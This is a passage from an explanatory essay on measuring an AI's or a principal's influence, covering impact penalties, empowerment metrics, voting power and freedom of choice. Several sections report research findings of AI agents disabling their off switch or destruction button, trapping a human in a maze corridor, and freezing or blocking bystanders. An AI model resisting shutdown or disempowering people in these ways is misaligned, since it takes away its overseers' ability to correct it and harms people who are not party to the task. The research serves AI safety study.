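A version that learned by trial and error, without planning ahead, also disabled the switch. It compared each action with doing nothing for one step, after which it could still disable the switch, so disabling it immediately seemed to change very little. In a simplified case, Turner and colleagues calculate a penalty of 1 for this comparison. Comparing with an actual shutdown would give a penalty of 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 at the discount rate they used.

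The auxiliary goals in these tests were random reward functions that had nothing to do with crates or switches, and in the crate world about five were enough. If an agent's abilities to pursue different goals were unrelated, the researchers would have needed an enormous sample to find a goal that resembled "leave the crate alone". They concluded that these abilities tend to rise and fall together.

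A year later, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, cut the list of auxiliary goals to one. They used SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which grid cells live or die according to their neighbours. The agent earned reward for creating cells of one colour or removing cells of another, and the researchers measured how much it disturbed green patterns that its reward ignored. For the auxiliary goal, they trained a small neural network to compress images of the game into one number, which they used as the auxiliary reward.

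Compared with an agent that pursued only the task, the penalized agent caused 28% as much disturbance in one task and 39% as much in another, and earned more reward in both. In a harder task it caused 63% as much disturbance but earned less reward, and in the last it cut disturbance by only a quarter. The agent did worse with four or eight auxiliary goals than with one, which surprised the researchers. When the penalty was heavy enough, the agent stopped moving.

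These are good results for an AI that has to leave a game board intact. Destroying a pattern in SafeLife probably makes most goals harder to reach, so an AI could detect the damage by measuring its effect on almost any goal. An undecided principal also faces choices that help some goals and harm others, and an AI can't detect that mix by measuring a single goal. In the three-holdings example, an AI that listed only goal 1 would count B as a pure gain over doing nothing and miss the principal's loss of goals 3 and 4.

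More recent work has focused on λ, which designers previously had to fix in advance. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends the penalty to arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts λ while the AI operates, with a statistical guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes.

### Raising what the method tries to preserve

Turner and colleagues designed the penalty to limit an AI's impact. An AI that gathers influence for its principal is supposed to have an impact, so it would have to raise attainable utility instead of preserving it. The simplest change is to remove the absolute value bars and reward the AI for the average change. The table scores both versions on the principal's chances of success in the three-holdings example, with all four goals on the list.

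| What the AI does | Change for goals 1 and 2 | Change for goals 3 and 4 | Penalty | Signed average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquires A | +0.1 | +0.1 | 0.1 | +0.1 |
| Acquires B | +0.6 | −0.4 | 0.5 | +0.1 |
| Acquires C | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The penalty measures how much the AI changes things, whether or not the change helps. It is lower for C, which is useless for all four goals, than for B, which guarantees two of them. It also penalizes A, which helps every goal by the same amount, although a penalty on the spread of the changes instead of their size would not.

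With the signed average, C falls to last place and A ties with B. The comparison with doing nothing no longer affects the ranking, because it subtracts the same 0.4 from every option. An AI that maximizes the signed average therefore maximizes average attainable utility over the listed goals. This is POWER with a distribution limited to those goals, and it has the same problems with choosing the goals and their units.

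Raising the quantity also brings back the behaviour that the penalty was meant to prevent. In the interview with AXRP, Turner considered replacing "do nothing" as the baseline with a policy that maximizes power over random goals. In a grid world, this would correctly keep the crate out of the corner. The host, Daniel Filan, pointed out that in the real world such a policy would mean accumulating many useful resources, and Turner agreed that it would be the wrong baseline there.

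Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind, described a subtler problem on another episode of AXRP. Suppose a person is about to eat a sandwich. Eating it removes every option that involves the sandwich, so an AI rewarded for keeping options open has a reason to take it away. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), which Krakovna co-wrote, addresses this by comparing the AI's actions with a baseline policy representing what would happen by default. The person eats the sandwich under the baseline too, so the AI gains nothing by saving it. The paper leaves open how to choose a baseline in settings where the default is not obvious.

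Krakovna also doubted that any measure of impact could be both useful and independent of human values. She cited the researcher Stuart Armstrong's example of an AI that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. Nobody minds if the water was ordinary, but people may mind if it was special in some way, and the AI cannot tell whether the loss matters without knowing something about human preferences.

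Filan raised a more basic objection in the conversation with Turner. When a robot breaks a vase, the harm seems to be that the owner can no longer display it, but the method measures what the robot can no longer do. Turner replied that designers know which actions a robot can take, while a person's possible actions are much harder to list. He added that if people can still correct the robot, its abilities put some limit on how much they can lose. He granted that a robot's abilities can differ from its owner's, since it might be able to drink more coffee per minute.

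### Counting the goals a person can attain

Heitzig and Potham (2025) measure the person's abilities directly in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*. They revised the proposal in August 2026 as *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. It combines the power of many people over time, but the part that applies to a single principal has two steps.

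The first step measures how capable a person is of attaining one goal. A goal g is a set of states of the world that would satisfy the person. In state s, their capability is

C(s, g) = 1, if s already fulfils g

C(s, g) = 0, if s is a final state that does not fulfil g

C(s, g) = γ × the expected value of C(s′, g), otherwise

where s′ is the next state and γ is the discount rate. C is a discounted probability of success. If γ is 0.9 and the person will certainly attain the goal in two steps, C is 0.81. If they have an even chance of attaining it then and none afterwards, C is about 0.41.

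The expected value depends on how the person would behave if they had goal g, so the AI needs a model that predicts behaviour for each goal, but it does not need to know which goal the person has. Using predicted behaviour avoids the problem that empowerment and POWER have with lotteries. Someone who has to pick the winning ticket out of 1,000 without knowing which it is has a capability of about 0.001 instead of nearly 1.

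The second step adds up the capabilities:

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ

The sum runs over all possible goals, and ζ (zeta) is a number greater than 1. A person who can immediately attain any one of eight goals with certainty, and no others, has an individual power of 3 bits.

### What the axioms rule out

Heitzig and Potham derive the second formula from a list of axioms, four of which show most clearly what kind of measure it is.

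Neutrality requires that individual power depend only on how many goals the person can attain to each degree, whatever those goals are. This rules out weighting some goals more than others, so the ability to get medical care cannot count for more than the ability to complete a stamp collection. The measure is then goal-symmetric, but it still depends on how the goals are listed, because splitting one goal into two gives it two terms in the sum.

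Unreachable-goal invariance requires that adding a goal the person cannot attain leave their power unchanged. Averaging the person's chances over goals violates this requirement. Holding A gives them an average chance of 50% over the four goals. Adding a fifth goal that they cannot reach with A lowers the average to 40%, although they can do everything they could before. The sum of their chances stays the same, so a sum meets the requirement.

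Under reliability preference, power rises when capability moves from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one. If a person's capabilities for two goals change from 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.3 and 0.7, their power must increase. This rules out a plain sum with ζ = 1, which would stay at 1, and any formula that gives a higher value when capability is spread more evenly.

Composition additivity requires the power of two independent situations combined to equal the sum of their separate powers, which rules out measuring power by a plain count of attainable goals. Suppose someone can choose any of eight careers and, independently, any of four towns. If each goal is a combination of a career and a town, they can attain 32 goals, but the separate counts add up to only 12. The base-2 logarithms of the counts satisfy the axiom, because 3 bits for careers plus 2 bits for towns equals 5 bits, the logarithm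 of 32.

A further axiom holds that delaying every goal equally must not change which of two situations gives more power, and this requires the form C^ζ. Together with continuity and an independence condition, and with bits as the unit, the axioms determine the measure except for the value of ζ and the way C is calculated. Many formulas satisfy Heitzig and Potham's axioms for capability, and they describe their choice of the simplest one as pragmatic.

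### Which outcomes count as goals

The table gives scores for the three-holdings example. The scores ignore any delay before the principal attains a goal, since an equal delay would not affect the ranking. The first two columns include only the four goals. The last two also count the "nothing" outcome as a goal, and they count C's 16 patterns either as 16 separate goals or as one goal that any pattern satisfies.

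| What the AI does | Four goals, ζ = 1 | Four goals, ζ = 2 | 16 patterns as separate goals, ζ = 2 | 16 patterns as one goal, ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquires A | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0.32 bits | 0.32 bits |
| Acquires B | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Acquires C | −∞ | −∞ | 4 bits | 0 bits |
| Does nothing | 0.68 bits | −0.64 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

With ζ = 2 and only the four goals, A's sum is 4 × 0.5² = 1, which gives 0 bits, while B's is 1 + 1 = 2, which gives 1 bit. In general, A scores 2 − ζ bits and B always scores 1, so B scores higher for every value of ζ that the axioms allow. Yet a principal who is equally likely to adopt any of the four goals has a 50% chance of success with either holding. B scores higher only because the measure gives extra weight to reliability.

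Heitzig and Potham defend this preference with a comparison involving the same arithmetic. They argue that a person who can choose between two certain outcomes has more power than one who can choose between two coin tosses. That is a reasonable view of power, but an undecided principal is certain of reaching only some of the goals they may adopt. If they come to want goal 3 or goal 4, they would rather have had the coin toss.

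C scores minus infinity in the first two columns because it serves none of the four goals and the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity. Heitzig and Potham rule out such scores with a coverage condition, which says that every possible state of the world must belong to at least one possible goal. The state a person is in now then always fulfils some goal, so the sum is at least 1 and individual power never falls below 0 bits. (The 2025 version had a weaker condition, which excluded minus infinity but allowed negative scores. The last two columns follow that version. If the present state fulfils a separate goal of its own, the newer condition adds 1 to every sum, which changes the scores but not their order.)

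The four goals alone violate the coverage condition, because "nothing" and the 16 patterns belong to none of them. An AI that follows the condition therefore has to count C's patterns as something a person might want, but the condition does not determine how many goals they make up. C scores 0 bits and comes last if they form one goal, but scores 4 bits and comes first if they form 16. Goals can also overlap, because they are sets of states. If every combination of patterns counted as a goal, there would be 65,535 of them, and C would score about 16 bits.

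Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the choice of goals can distort the measure, through error or manipulation, because some goals come in many more variations than others or are much broader. They suggest making every state a goal as one remedy, so that the AI's model of the world determines the list. But in 2025 they had rejected a similar rule, partly because it would work badly when someone refined the model. For example, recording the colour of B's labels would again raise B's score.

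They mainly defend the goal family by arguing that an AI could derive it from the general knowledge of human goals in large language models. The AI would need statistics about what people want but no data about a particular person, which would reduce the harm from misreading that person. This is an advantage for an undecided principal, although the list might omit goals that people rarely write about. They also describe a middle course, in which the AI learns about a person's actual goals and gives the more likely ones more weight in the sum. The measure would then become less neutral as the principal made up their mind.

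### Reliability, delay and behaviour

The axioms require ζ to be greater than 1 but do not say how much greater. Heitzig and Potham prefer 2, for symmetry. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, each a goal, ignoring the state the person starts in. If the person can bring about any outcome with certainty, their power is 2 bits. If the same outcome happens whatever they do, it is 0. If chance picks an outcome at random and the person has no influence, it is 2 × (1 − ζ). Setting ζ to 2 makes this −2, the exact opposite of the value for complete control. It also simplifies some related formulas. Neither reason bears on how much a person would give up for certainty.

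Heitzig and Potham justify discounting by arguing that goals can become irrelevant over time, and note that a smaller γ favours goals a person can attain soon. Suppose one holding lets the principal attain either of two goals in a year, while another lets them attain any of four in ten years. With ζ = 2, the sums are 2γ² and 4γ²⁰, so the second holding gives more power only if γ is above about 0.962 per year. An AI would choose the first holding at γ = 0.95 and the second at 0.97. As with POWER, someone has to choose the rate before the principal has said how long they can wait.

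The remaining choice is how to model people's behaviour. Heitzig and Potham suggest a mixture of habit, which reflects social norms, and imperfect planning, in which a person usually picks the better option but sometimes makes mistakes. They argue that the AI can use such a model without guessing anyone's actual goals, which change over time and which observers cannot reliably infer from behaviour. The model also gives the AI a reason to help people think and plan better, since that raises their capabilities.

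Some parts of the model are there for the incentives they create. In the 2025 version, the person expects the AI to take the worst action it has not ruled out. Heitzig and Potham say they chose this assumption to encourage the AI to make commitments, not because it is realistic. If the model underestimated the person, the AI would count goals as unattainable when the person could easily have achieved them, and might trade those goals away.

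### How the AI would behave

Heitzig and Potham prove several results about AI behaviour in simplified situations, including one about how many options to offer a person. Suppose the person is nine times as likely to pick the option they want as any particular wrong one. With two options they succeed 90% of the time, and with ζ = 2 their power is 0.70 bits. With eight options they succeed 56% of the time but have more to choose from, and their power peaks at 1.34 bits. With 64 options they succeed so rarely that their power is 0 bits, the same as with one option. An AI maximizing empowerment would offer as many options as it could. The best number depends on ζ and falls from eight to four if ζ is 3.

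They also find that the AI would sometimes ask for confirmation. In their example, a person wants the AI to do one of two things, makes a mistake 10% of the time, and has a γ of 0.99. If the AI obeys the first instruction, the person's capability for either goal is 0.89. If it asks them to confirm once, the figure rises to 0.96. A second confirmation lowers it slightly, because the extra delay and the chance of a mistaken answer outweigh the benefit. The AI eventually obeys, because otherwise the person could not attain either goal. In this example, at least, the measure allows people to use up their options, whereas one of the main worries about maximizing empowerment was that it would stop them from doing so.

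Heitzig and Potham also find that an AI able to make binding promises would usually do so, because people can plan better when they know how it will act. They expect the AI to withhold the means of self-harm unless it thinks the person will probably not use them, though they have not analyzed this formally.

Their model's results on shutdown are more troubling. The AI can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. For most settings, it would leave the pause button working but disable the other, because its destruction would permanently end its help to the person. In one calculation, the person has 100 bits of power with the AI's help and 90 without it. If the AI expects the person to press pause more than about one time in eleven, it disables that button as well. Turner and colleagues penalized gains to stop an AI from protecting itself like this. Measuring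 the person's power does not prevent it, because part of that power depends on the AI.

For the same reason, individual power can be high even when a person depends on an AI for almost everything. Heitzig and Potham propose that the AI assume a small chance of breaking down or turning against people, which would give it a reason to leave them able to manage alone. They also warn that an AI could gain more power than the person it serves, for example by making discoveries that only it can understand. They consider it debatable whether this is a problem when the person's power also rises.

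They think the measure will almost certainly miss some important aspects of power, so they recommend that the AI favour actions that score well without always taking the highest-scoring one. They worry that training could give the AI convenient but inaccurate beliefs, especially about human behaviour, and lead to "wishful thinking" about how much people can do. They have not yet tested the method in large settings with real people, and they call for independent researchers to try to break it.

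## Influence among rivals: shares and voting power

The measures discussed so far mostly describe what one person can do in a given situation. When several people pursue goals in the same world, each person's situation includes the others' resources and goals. A person's influence can therefore fall even if their own resources do not change.

### Amounts and shares

Suppose an undecided principal owns 10 of the 100 units of wealth in a town, and their AI can choose between two plans. Under the first, the whole town grows richer and the principal ends up with 20 units out of 400, which doubles their wealth but halves their share, from 10% to 5%. Under the second, most of the neighbours go bankrupt and the principal ends up with 12 units out of 40, which raises their wealth by only a fifth but triples their share, to 30%.

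A principal who turns out to need an operation costing 15 should prefer the first plan. One who wants to become mayor, or to buy the town's only seafront plot, probably does better under the second, because they have to outspend other people. So neither plan dominates the other. Roughly, a goal depends on amounts when people can produce more of what it requires, and on shares when the supply is fixed or success means beating someone else. Tarsney's point that options can't always be ranked by power without information about final goals therefore applies even to two sums of money, when other people's money matters too.

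How much a share can buy also depends on what the others want. If nobody else cares about the seafront, 12 units may be far more than the plot costs, but those 12 units, a 30% share, won't be enough if one rival owns the other 28 and wants the plot badly.

In Christiano's picture of the long run, the total is fixed because nobody can add stars, so ranking outcomes by amount or by share gives the same order. But how much someone gains from a larger share still depends on their goals. Someone who wants as many happy lives as possible gains twice as much from 2% of the stars as from 1%. Someone who wants a quiet valley needs far less than 1%, and has no use for more unless a rival threatens the valley. An AI that fights hard for every extra percentage point serves the first person's goal, but may start conflicts that the second would have given up resources to avoid.

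### Counting decisive votes

People who study voting rules began measuring influence without reference to anyone's wishes long before AI researchers did. Luther Martin, a Maryland delegate, made a crude attempt at the American Constitutional Convention in 1787. The British geneticist Lionel Penrose published the first systematic method in 1946, but few social scientists noticed. According to *A Priori Voting Power* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2003), the American lawyer John Banzhaf reinvented much of it in 1965.

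Penrose began with how often a voter ends up on the winning side. Suppose everybody votes yes or no by flipping a coin, and let r be the probability that a particular voter gets the result they voted for. Even someone whose vote never matters gets it half the time, by luck. Penrose removed the luck:

ψ = 2r − 1

This number, ψ (psi), is 0 for a voter whose vote never affects the outcome and 1 for a voter who alone decides every outcome. It also equals the probability that the voter is decisive, meaning that the others' votes leave the outcome up to this voter.

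Suppose three shareholders hold 50, 49 and 1 of a company's 100 votes, and a motion needs 51 to pass. For each shareholder, the other two can vote in four ways. The holder of 50 is decisive in three of them, whenever at least one of the others votes yes. The holders of 49 and 1 are each decisive in only one, when the holder of 50 votes yes and the remaining shareholder votes no.

| Votes held | Probability of being decisive | Banzhaf index | Shapley–Shubik index |
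|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3/4 | 60% | 67% |
| 49 | 1/4 | 20% | 17% |
| 1 | 1/4 | 20% | 17% |

If three people hold 50, 49 and 1 votes and a decision needs 51, the holder of 1 vote has as much power on the Banzhaf index as the holder of 49, because each can form a majority only with the holder of 50. If an AI's principal held the 1 vote, buying 48 more from the holder of 49 would leave the principal's power unchanged. If the principal held 49, buying one vote from the holder of 50 would triple the principal's power.

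The measure can also be expressed in money. Suppose you will gain £1 million if a motion passes and lose £1 million if it fails, and you know nothing about how anyone will vote. The right to cast a shareholder's votes is then worth ψ million pounds to you. In this company, that is £750,000 for the block of 50 and £250,000 for either of the others.

Real institutions have mistaken votes for influence. In the 1958 Council of Ministers of what is now the European Union, France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one, with 12 needed to pass a measure. Any combination of the other five countries had an even number of votes, so Luxembourg's vote could never raise a total from 11 to 12, which left the country with no voting power.

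The last two columns of the table express influence as a share. The Banzhaf index divides each voter's ψ by the total for all voters. The Shapley–Shubik index, which Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik derived from game theory in 1954, instead estimates how much of a fixed prize each voter can expect to win when the members of a winning coalition bargain over it. It is calculated by lining up the voters in every possible order and counting how often each of them brings the total up to 51.

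Felsenthal and Machover insist on distinguishing influence over an outcome from a share of a prize. With three equal voters, each has a ψ of 1/4 if motions need unanimity and 1/2 if they need a majority. Moving from unanimity to majority rule therefore doubles everybody's influence, but each voter's share stays at one third. *Voting power measurement* (Felsenthal and Machover 2005) traces much confusion in the field to scholars who treated influence like money, as something that can be added up and transferred. If France, Germany and Belgium had voted as a bloc in 1958, the bloc's power would have been 0.75, not the 0.8125 that comes from adding their separate figures. Taylor's theorem about coalitions belongs with the Shapley–Shubik index, because both concern shares of a prize that always add up to 1.

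The sociologist James Coleman objected in 1971 that in most votes there are no spoils to divide. A group decides whether to do something, and the consequences affect everyone. This favours Penrose's measure for an undecided principal, who may want a law passed rather than a payment for helping to pass it.

Neither measure accounts for what a decision can achieve. In the three-holdings example, only the principal votes on how to use their holdings, so their ψ is 1 whether they hold A, B, C or nothing.

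### Voters who flip coins

Penrose's measure unrealistically treats each vote as a coin flip and takes no account of what voters want. Felsenthal and Machover leave preferences out on purpose, because they want to measure a priori voting power, the part of a member's influence that comes from the rules alone. From 1995, for example, the four largest members of the European Union had ten votes each in the Council. This gave them equal a priori power, though their actual influence also depended on diplomatic skill, political weight and the issue at hand. Another reason to leave out preferences is that they change from one issue to the next, while a voting rule may last for decades.

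The political scientists Geoffrey Garrett and George Tsebelis argued in 1999 against applying power indices to the European Union, because the indices leave out governments' policy preferences and the rules on who proposes legislation. Felsenthal and Machover (2000), in *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power*, blamed much of this debate on confusion about what voting power means and called for a unified approach to a priori and actual voting power.

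Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx (2002), in *The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power*, made a more damaging criticism. Counting the combinations of votes in which a voter is decisive gives every combination the same weight, which amounts to assuming that voters flip coins. The count therefore depends on an empirical assumption as well as arithmetic, and election results contradict that assumption. If a million voters flipped coins, the margin would typically be about a tenth of a percentage point, far smaller than the margins in real elections.

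The assumption that voters flip coins also affects comparisons between voters. If they did, a state with four times as many voters would have margins half as wide. In American presidential elections from 1960 to 2000, Gelman and colleagues found that margins were only about 20% narrower in states with four times as many voters. In 1968, Banzhaf claimed to have shown mathematically that the Electoral College gives citizens of large states too much power. That result depends on elections being much closer in large states than in small ones. When Gelman and colleagues simulated the 2000 election by adding random variation to the actual results, a voter's power did not depend strongly on the size of their state.

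They offered no neutral replacement. Equalizing voting power as they estimated it would mean giving New Mexico less weight because its vote was close in 2000, giving Massachusetts more, and revising both weights whenever opinion changed. They thought weights proportional to population were a reasonable default.

Assuming this kind of ignorance suits the drafter of a constitution, who cannot know what members will disagree about in thirty years, but it suits an AI buying shares much less well. The holder of the single vote is decisive half the time if the holders of 50 and 49 votes always oppose each other, and never if they always agree. The figure of 1/4 is right only for someone who knows nothing about the other two. An AI with an undecided principal doesn't know what its principal will want, but it may know a great deal about the rivals, and a priori voting power leaves out information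 about both.

### POWER with two agents

Turner and colleagues left open when an agent that seeks POWER takes it from others. Edouard Harris and Simon Suo studied this question in *Instrumental convergence* (2022), using a small maze with 31 open cells. Two agents, representing a human and an AI, move through the maze simultaneously. Harris and Suo first trained the human to act optimally under each of many random reward functions while the AI moved at random. They then froze the human's behaviour and trained the AI against it, giving the AI its own random reward functions. This training order represents an AI that learns much faster than people do. The human's POWER in each position therefore reflects habits learned before the AI became capable.

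Even though the two agents' goals were statistically independent, positions that gave one agent more POWER tended to give the other less. The table gives the correlation between their POWER across all positions.

| | Agents can share a cell | Agents cannot share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

When the agents could get in each other's way, short-sighted agents both did better by keeping their distance, which slightly reduced the conflict. The conflict grew for far-sighted agents. The AI's POWER was highest where it could trap the human in the maze's dead-end corridor. This effect appeared fairly suddenly once the discount factor γ rose above about 0.9. In an earlier experiment on a nine-cell grid, the conflict in POWER disappeared only when the correlation between the two agents' rewards reached about 0.2.

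Some of this conflict comes from the set-up. Rewards are assigned to pairs of positions, so the human's reward for standing in a given cell changes when the AI moves. If each agent cared only about its own cell, and they could pass through each other, the AI's position would not affect the human's POWER. The corridor result is more convincing because it depends on a physical obstruction that people would recognize. But the human cannot adapt to the AI, which makes the human easier to trap. Harris and Suo also present their results as examples of what can happen, not as a systematic study.

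### Helping one person at another's cost

The AI in the maze was acting for itself, but an AI that raises someone else's influence can do similar harm. Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) found this in a set of grid worlds in *When Empowerment Disempowers*. Each world contains a user, a bystander and an assistant that knows neither person's goals. Both people earn a reward for reaching a star, and they can stand on it at the same time, so they have no reason to compete. The researchers trained assistants to maximize one of four goal-free measures of the user's position. One was an estimate of empowerment, and the others used the number, variety or spread of states the user might reach.

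In the first world, the user starts boxed into a corner. The assistant learned to free them by pushing a box into a hallway, which trapped the bystander. It could have helped the user just as much by stepping aside, and it could have pulled the box back afterwards, but its objective gave it no reason to do either. Bystanders also lost control when the assistant could only push boxes, and when it had no body and could move any box on the grid. In the last world, the assistant could freeze the bystander for four steps, and did so more often as training went on. All four measures showed the same pattern.

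Yang and colleagues then moved the star and the key that people must collect first, producing 110 variations of the first world. The empowerment-maximizing assistant reduced the bystander's control in 106 of them. In the other four, the star was in the hallway, which kept the assistant from blocking it. The variations all share the same walls, boxes and starting positions, so they are not independent tests. The researchers designed the layouts by hand and say the effect needs a bottleneck, such as a hallway only one person can pass through at a time. Homes, hospitals and markets have many bottlenecks, but the study does not show how often an assistant there would exploit them.

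Yang and colleagues' simple remedy was to maximize the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. This raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. The user's reward fell significantly. Yang and colleagues also doubt that the remedy would scale to many bystanders, since the assistant would need to know what each of them can do.

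Adding up bits also means that one person's gain of a bit offsets another person's loss of a bit. Suppose the user and the bystander can each bring about eight outcomes, for 3 bits each and 6 in total. If an AI leaves the bystander with one outcome (0 bits) and gives the user 64 (6 bits), the total is still 6.

### Adding up power across people

Heitzig and Potham chose a formula that rules out this trade. They combine the individual powers I of everyone affected into a single number:

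P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ I)

The sum runs over people, and ξ (xi) is a positive number that sets how strongly the measure favours equality. With ξ = 1, if two people have 3 bits each, P is 2 bits. If one has 6 bits and the other has none, P is about −0.02 bits.

The formula follows from another list of axioms. One requires that P stay the same if two people exchange positions. Another requires that P rise when power moves from a stronger person to a weaker one without reversing their order. Under a third, no gain to one person can make up for some losses to an equally powerful person. The most unusual axiom requires that adding an all-powerful person to the population leave P unchanged, so the power of the very strongest counts for almost nothing.

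How much protection this gives depends on ξ. Heitzig and Potham prove that if everyone has 1 bit, taking one person's last bit cannot be justified by any gains to k others, however large, as long as

k ≤ 2^ξ − 1

With ξ = 1, k is 1, so the person is safe from a trade that benefits only one other. If there are two others, the AI would make the trade once each of them ended up with more than 2 bits. With ξ = 10 the person is safe from trades that benefit up to 1,023 others, and with ξ = 20 the limit is more than a million. The axioms require only that ξ be positive.

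These are substantial moral commitments. A utilitarian might accept one person's loss for a thousand large gains, and someone who thinks people are entitled to what they earn would reject the transfers to the weak. Heitzig and Potham concede that some of the axioms may seem extreme, but defend them on the grounds that each person has certain minimal rights. They expect the AI to divide money equally in ordinary cases. It would also treat somebody who gave up their possessions to enter a monastery as among those most in need of help.

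The formula also depends on who counts as a person, an issue that Heitzig and Potham expect to arise on a large scale. If the AI counts everyone alive, each birth adds a term to the sum and lowers P. For example, P falls from 3 to 2 when a person with 3 bits is joined by another with 3 bits.

When the AI estimates what one person can attain, it predicts everyone else's behaviour by averaging over all the goals they might have, which is similar to assuming that voters flip coins. A person whose neighbours are all known to oppose them may therefore appear more capable than they are.

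In the three-holdings example, suppose a neighbour already owns B, so the AI can get it for the principal only by taking it from the neighbour. Let ζ be 2 and ξ be 1, and count "nothing" as a goal and the 16 patterns together as one goal. Before the AI acts, the principal has 0 bits of individual power and the neighbour has 1. Taking B gives the principal 1 bit and the neighbour 0, so P stays at −0.58. Acquiring A raises the principal to 0.32 bits, leaves the neighbour at 1, and raises P to −0.38. An AI that maximized P would acquire A, while one that maximized only the principal's individual power would take B.

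### Neutrality toward everyone else

An AI that gathers influence for one principal can be neutral among that person's possible goals and still favor that person over others. If it measures influence as a share of the total, it must favor its principal, because a larger share for one person means a smaller share for someone else. If it measures absolute influence, it can sometimes increase everyone's influence, for example by replacing a unanimity rule with majority voting or by teaching people to use what they already own.

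Applying the equal-benefit test to people instead of goals would require the AI to help everyone equally, so it would no longer be gathering influence for its principal in particular. A weaker requirement is that the AI leave nobody worse off than if it had done nothing. This would rule out taking the neighbour's B or blocking the hallway, but it would still allow the AI to make its principal a thousand times richer while everyone else's wealth stayed the same. The others would then lose every auction and probably most elections. Whether that leaves them worse off depends on whether their goals concern amounts or shares.

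The requirement is also hard to apply when rivals have AIs of their own. If 100 equal groups each set an AI to increase their share, the efforts may cancel out, leaving every group with the same 1% after spending heavily. A group that holds back alone loses share, so restraint makes sense for each group only if the others can see it and match it.

Apart from fairness, the principal also has an interest in how the AI treats other people. The principal might come to want a just society, the affection of their neighbours, or a share in decisions that nobody dominates. If the AI has already impoverished the neighbours, those goals will be impossible or much harder to achieve.

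## The case that every measure favours some values

Every measure described so far depends on a choice that helps some goals more than others: the basket of goods used to value money, the horizon for empowerment, the distribution for POWER, and the list of goals for individual power. Some philosophers and economists argue that no definition could avoid such a choice. Many of their arguments are older than the AI research and come from attempts to measure a person's freedom.

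### Counting options

The simplest measure of freedom is the number of options a person has. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, showed that just three axioms lead to this measure. The axioms govern how to rank sets of options, such as the jobs open to someone, by the freedom each set offers. First, any two sets with one option each offer equal freedom. Second, a set of two options offers more freedom than either option alone. Third, if two sets both lack some option, adding it to both does not change how they compare.

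The only transitive ranking that satisfies all three axioms is the one that ranks sets by their number of options, though each axiom seems harmless on its own. Foster (2010) gives a short proof in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*. Suppose one person can become a baker or a nurse, and another can become a pilot or a clerk. "Baker" alone ties with "pilot" alone, so adding "nurse" to both makes baker-or-nurse tie with pilot-or-nurse. "Nurse" alone ties with "clerk" alone, so adding "pilot" to both makes pilot-or-nurse tie with pilot-or-clerk. By transitivity, the two people have equal freedom. The same steps show that any two sets of equal size tie, and because an extra option always helps, a larger set always beats a smaller one.

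Pattanaik and Xu themselves call counting a "naive principle". Foster traces the counting rule mainly to the first axiom, which treats every option as equally valuable and so leaves only the number of options to compare. Even if an extra option may add nothing, and removing a shared option may change a comparison, the only rules that remain count options up to some limit and ignore the rest.

*Welfare, Freedom and Social Choice* is Amartya Sen's reply to the special issue containing Pattanaik and Xu's article. Sen objected that the quality of options matters as well as their number. If we measure freedom by counting options, someone choosing among three jobs they think dreadful has exactly as much freedom as someone choosing among three they would love.

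The philosopher Charles Taylor had made a similar objection in 1979, in an essay on negative liberty. He compared Britain with Albania, which had abolished religion but probably had far fewer traffic lights. Only a minority of Londoners worshipped in public, while all of them had to stop at the lights, so a count of restricted acts might well show that Britain restricted its people more. Taylor thought it absurd to call Albania the freer country for that reason, since worship matters more than crossing a junction a minute sooner. A count can reflect this difference only after somebody has judged which acts are significant.

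Ian Carter defended measurement without such judgements in *A Measure of Freedom* (1999). In Carter's view, freedom has value apart from the value of the particular things a person is free to do, partly because people are fallible and cannot foresee which options will matter. Anyone who values freedom for that reason needs to know how much of it there is, regardless of what it is freedom to do. Carter proposed to measure the physical extent of the actions open to a person, taking into account which of them the person can perform together. On this approach, the Albanian case is not necessarily an objection to counting, because a state that stamps out religion also has to stop people meeting, publishing and travelling, and a full count would include those restrictions.

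Carter's argument applies to an undecided principal. It gives them a good reason to prefer a larger set of options that contains the smaller one, but a much weaker reason to swap two options for 16 different ones, as an AI would by choosing holding C over B in the three-holdings example. That swap makes sense only if each of the 16 is about as likely to matter as each of the two. The physical unit is also biased, since walking across a field takes up far more space and time than signing a will.

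Foster reports a result that makes the hidden assumption explicit. Kenneth Arrow proposed that someone unsure of their future preferences should average the value of the best available option over the preferences they might come to have, much as POWER does. If every possible ranking of the options is equally likely, this average depends only on the number of options. Counting options is then the right rule for someone who thinks they are as likely to prefer a dreadful job to a wonderful one as the reverse.

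People do seem to think of freedom as a quantity. *Freedom counts* (Ferreira et al.) reports a cross-country experiment in which a large majority of participants ranked sets of options by size when they judged freedom, but the rules they used to judge which set would make someone better off varied widely. An AI gathering influence for a principal needs to judge what would make the principal better off at least as much as it needs to judge freedom.

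Combining the quantity and quality of options in one measure also causes problems. *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice* sets out five plausible conditions and argues that they cannot all hold. Three of them are that a single option offers no valuable freedom of choice, that an extra option never reduces it, and that an option every rational person would reject adds nothing. Suppose everyone agrees that a job in Lisbon is better than one in Paris or Rome, but reasonable people differ over Paris and Rome. Someone offered only Lisbon has no choice. If Paris and then Rome are added, everyone would still reject them in favour of Lisbon, so the freedom of choice still has no value. But a choice between Paris and Rome has some value, and adding Lisbon should not reduce it. Freedom to choose among the same three jobs therefore comes out as both worthless and valuable, depending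 on the order in which they were added.

### All-purpose goods

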